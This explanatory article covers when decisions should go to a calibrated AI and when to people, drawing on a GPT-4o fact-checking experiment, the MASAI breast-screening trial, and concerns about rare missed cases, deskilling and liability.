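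Suppose an AI says that a statement has a probability x of being true, and its probabilities are calibrated. If you go along with the AI, you will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they have seen the AI's probability. To get the most right answers, the machine should decide whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

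To measure V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each from a Wikipedia-based collection in which about 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access. They could search the web themselves and earned more for accurate answers.

When the AI gave a statement a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had useful evidence to add. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by copying the AI. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide the statements in those two ranges and leave the rest, a little under half of all statements, to people.

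The researchers then tested this rule against four alternatives on a new group of about 2,000 people. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, shown one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
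| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have judged 73.3% of the statements correctly. Dividing the statements between people and the AI raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. This was also 2.6 points more accurate than showing people every prediction, and it took less than half the human effort. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, so nearly all the benefit came from deciding whether a person or the AI should judge each statement.

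Agarwal and colleagues estimated that optimally combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities would give an accuracy of about 75.3%. People who saw every prediction had at least as much information but scored well below that, which is good evidence that people misweigh the information they have.

The main reason was overconfidence in their own findings. In the first group, 29% of the statements people called definitely false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment used their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

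Dividing the work becomes less valuable as the AI improves. The researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and let it search the web. It classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The same rule would leave 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. This assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's, which nobody has tested. The researchers also checked a sample of 20 of the model's remaining errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the collection.

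The boundaries of 33% and 69% apply only to this task, where both mistakes were equally bad. A hospital that copied them would let the machine dismiss a case that is 20% likely to be real. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action, the threshold for acting is 4.8%. That case is well above it, and people should judge the doubtful cases near 4.8%.

### Separate roles in radiology

In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should have separate roles because radiologists don't know when to trust the AI over their own judgement. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the press release for the editorial, describes three ways to do this. The AI could prepare a patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist could read the scan first and leave the AI to draft the report.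 Or the hospital could divide up the cases, with the AI clearing some normal scans by itself.

Only the third arrangement resembles the fact-checking rule. In the first, a radiologist still relies on the AI's work, and a patient history that leaves out an earlier tumour could mislead them as badly as a wrong flag. Rajpurkar and Topol propose these arrangements for hospitals to test, so the editorial isn't evidence that any of them work.

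The best evidence for redistributing radiologists' work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

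Earlier results showed that this reduced the number of readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under normal screening. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in early 2026, which included cancers found between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. The AI group had 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the normal screening group. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

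The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI group did not do appreciably worse, and it succeeded. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women. The trial is still much stronger evidence than an experiment with a few dozen mammograms, because the radiologists were doing their normal work at the normal base rate and the researchers also followed up women who had not been recalled.

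At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show that a machine can safely clear scans by itself. It also can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of giving high-risk mammograms a second reader.

### Cases that nobody sees

The strongest objection to automatic decisions is that a system can be accurate on average but fail badly on one unusual kind of case. Suppose it clears 10,000 scans and is wrong about ten. If all ten patients have the same rare cancer, the system may be missing that cancer every time, and its average accuracy won't show this.

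Call workers in Allegheny County investigated many of the reports whose risk scores were too low because of a software fault. They couldn't have done so if the county had automatically closed low-scoring cases.

An organisation can guard against this by having people review a random sample of unflagged cases. The sample has to be large, because only about one in every 940 cases the example system leaves unflagged is real. A sample of 1,000 has only about a 65% chance of including at least one. Reviewers may also miss a real case that is in the sample, because people overlook more targets when targets are rare.

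People may also lose skills they no longer practise. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed too, so the study doesn't prove that the AI weakened the doctors' skills. But a radiologist who saw only the uncertain scans would get much less practice at recognising normal ones, and would have to read every scan if the system failed.

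Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the machine's mistakes. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient knows who read the scan, but when software clears the scan, the fault may lie with the developer, the hospital manager who set the threshold or the official who approved the system. RSNA lists liability among the concerns that have slowed the adoption of AI in radiology. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that independent bodies could certify how systems work in practice, but certification wouldn't by itself settle who compensates the patient.

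For this reason, some organisations may want a person to make every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, doing so reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even when people could see the AI's predictions. That loss might be worth accepting to make someone responsible for each decision, but only if that person has the time and evidence to disagree with the machine.
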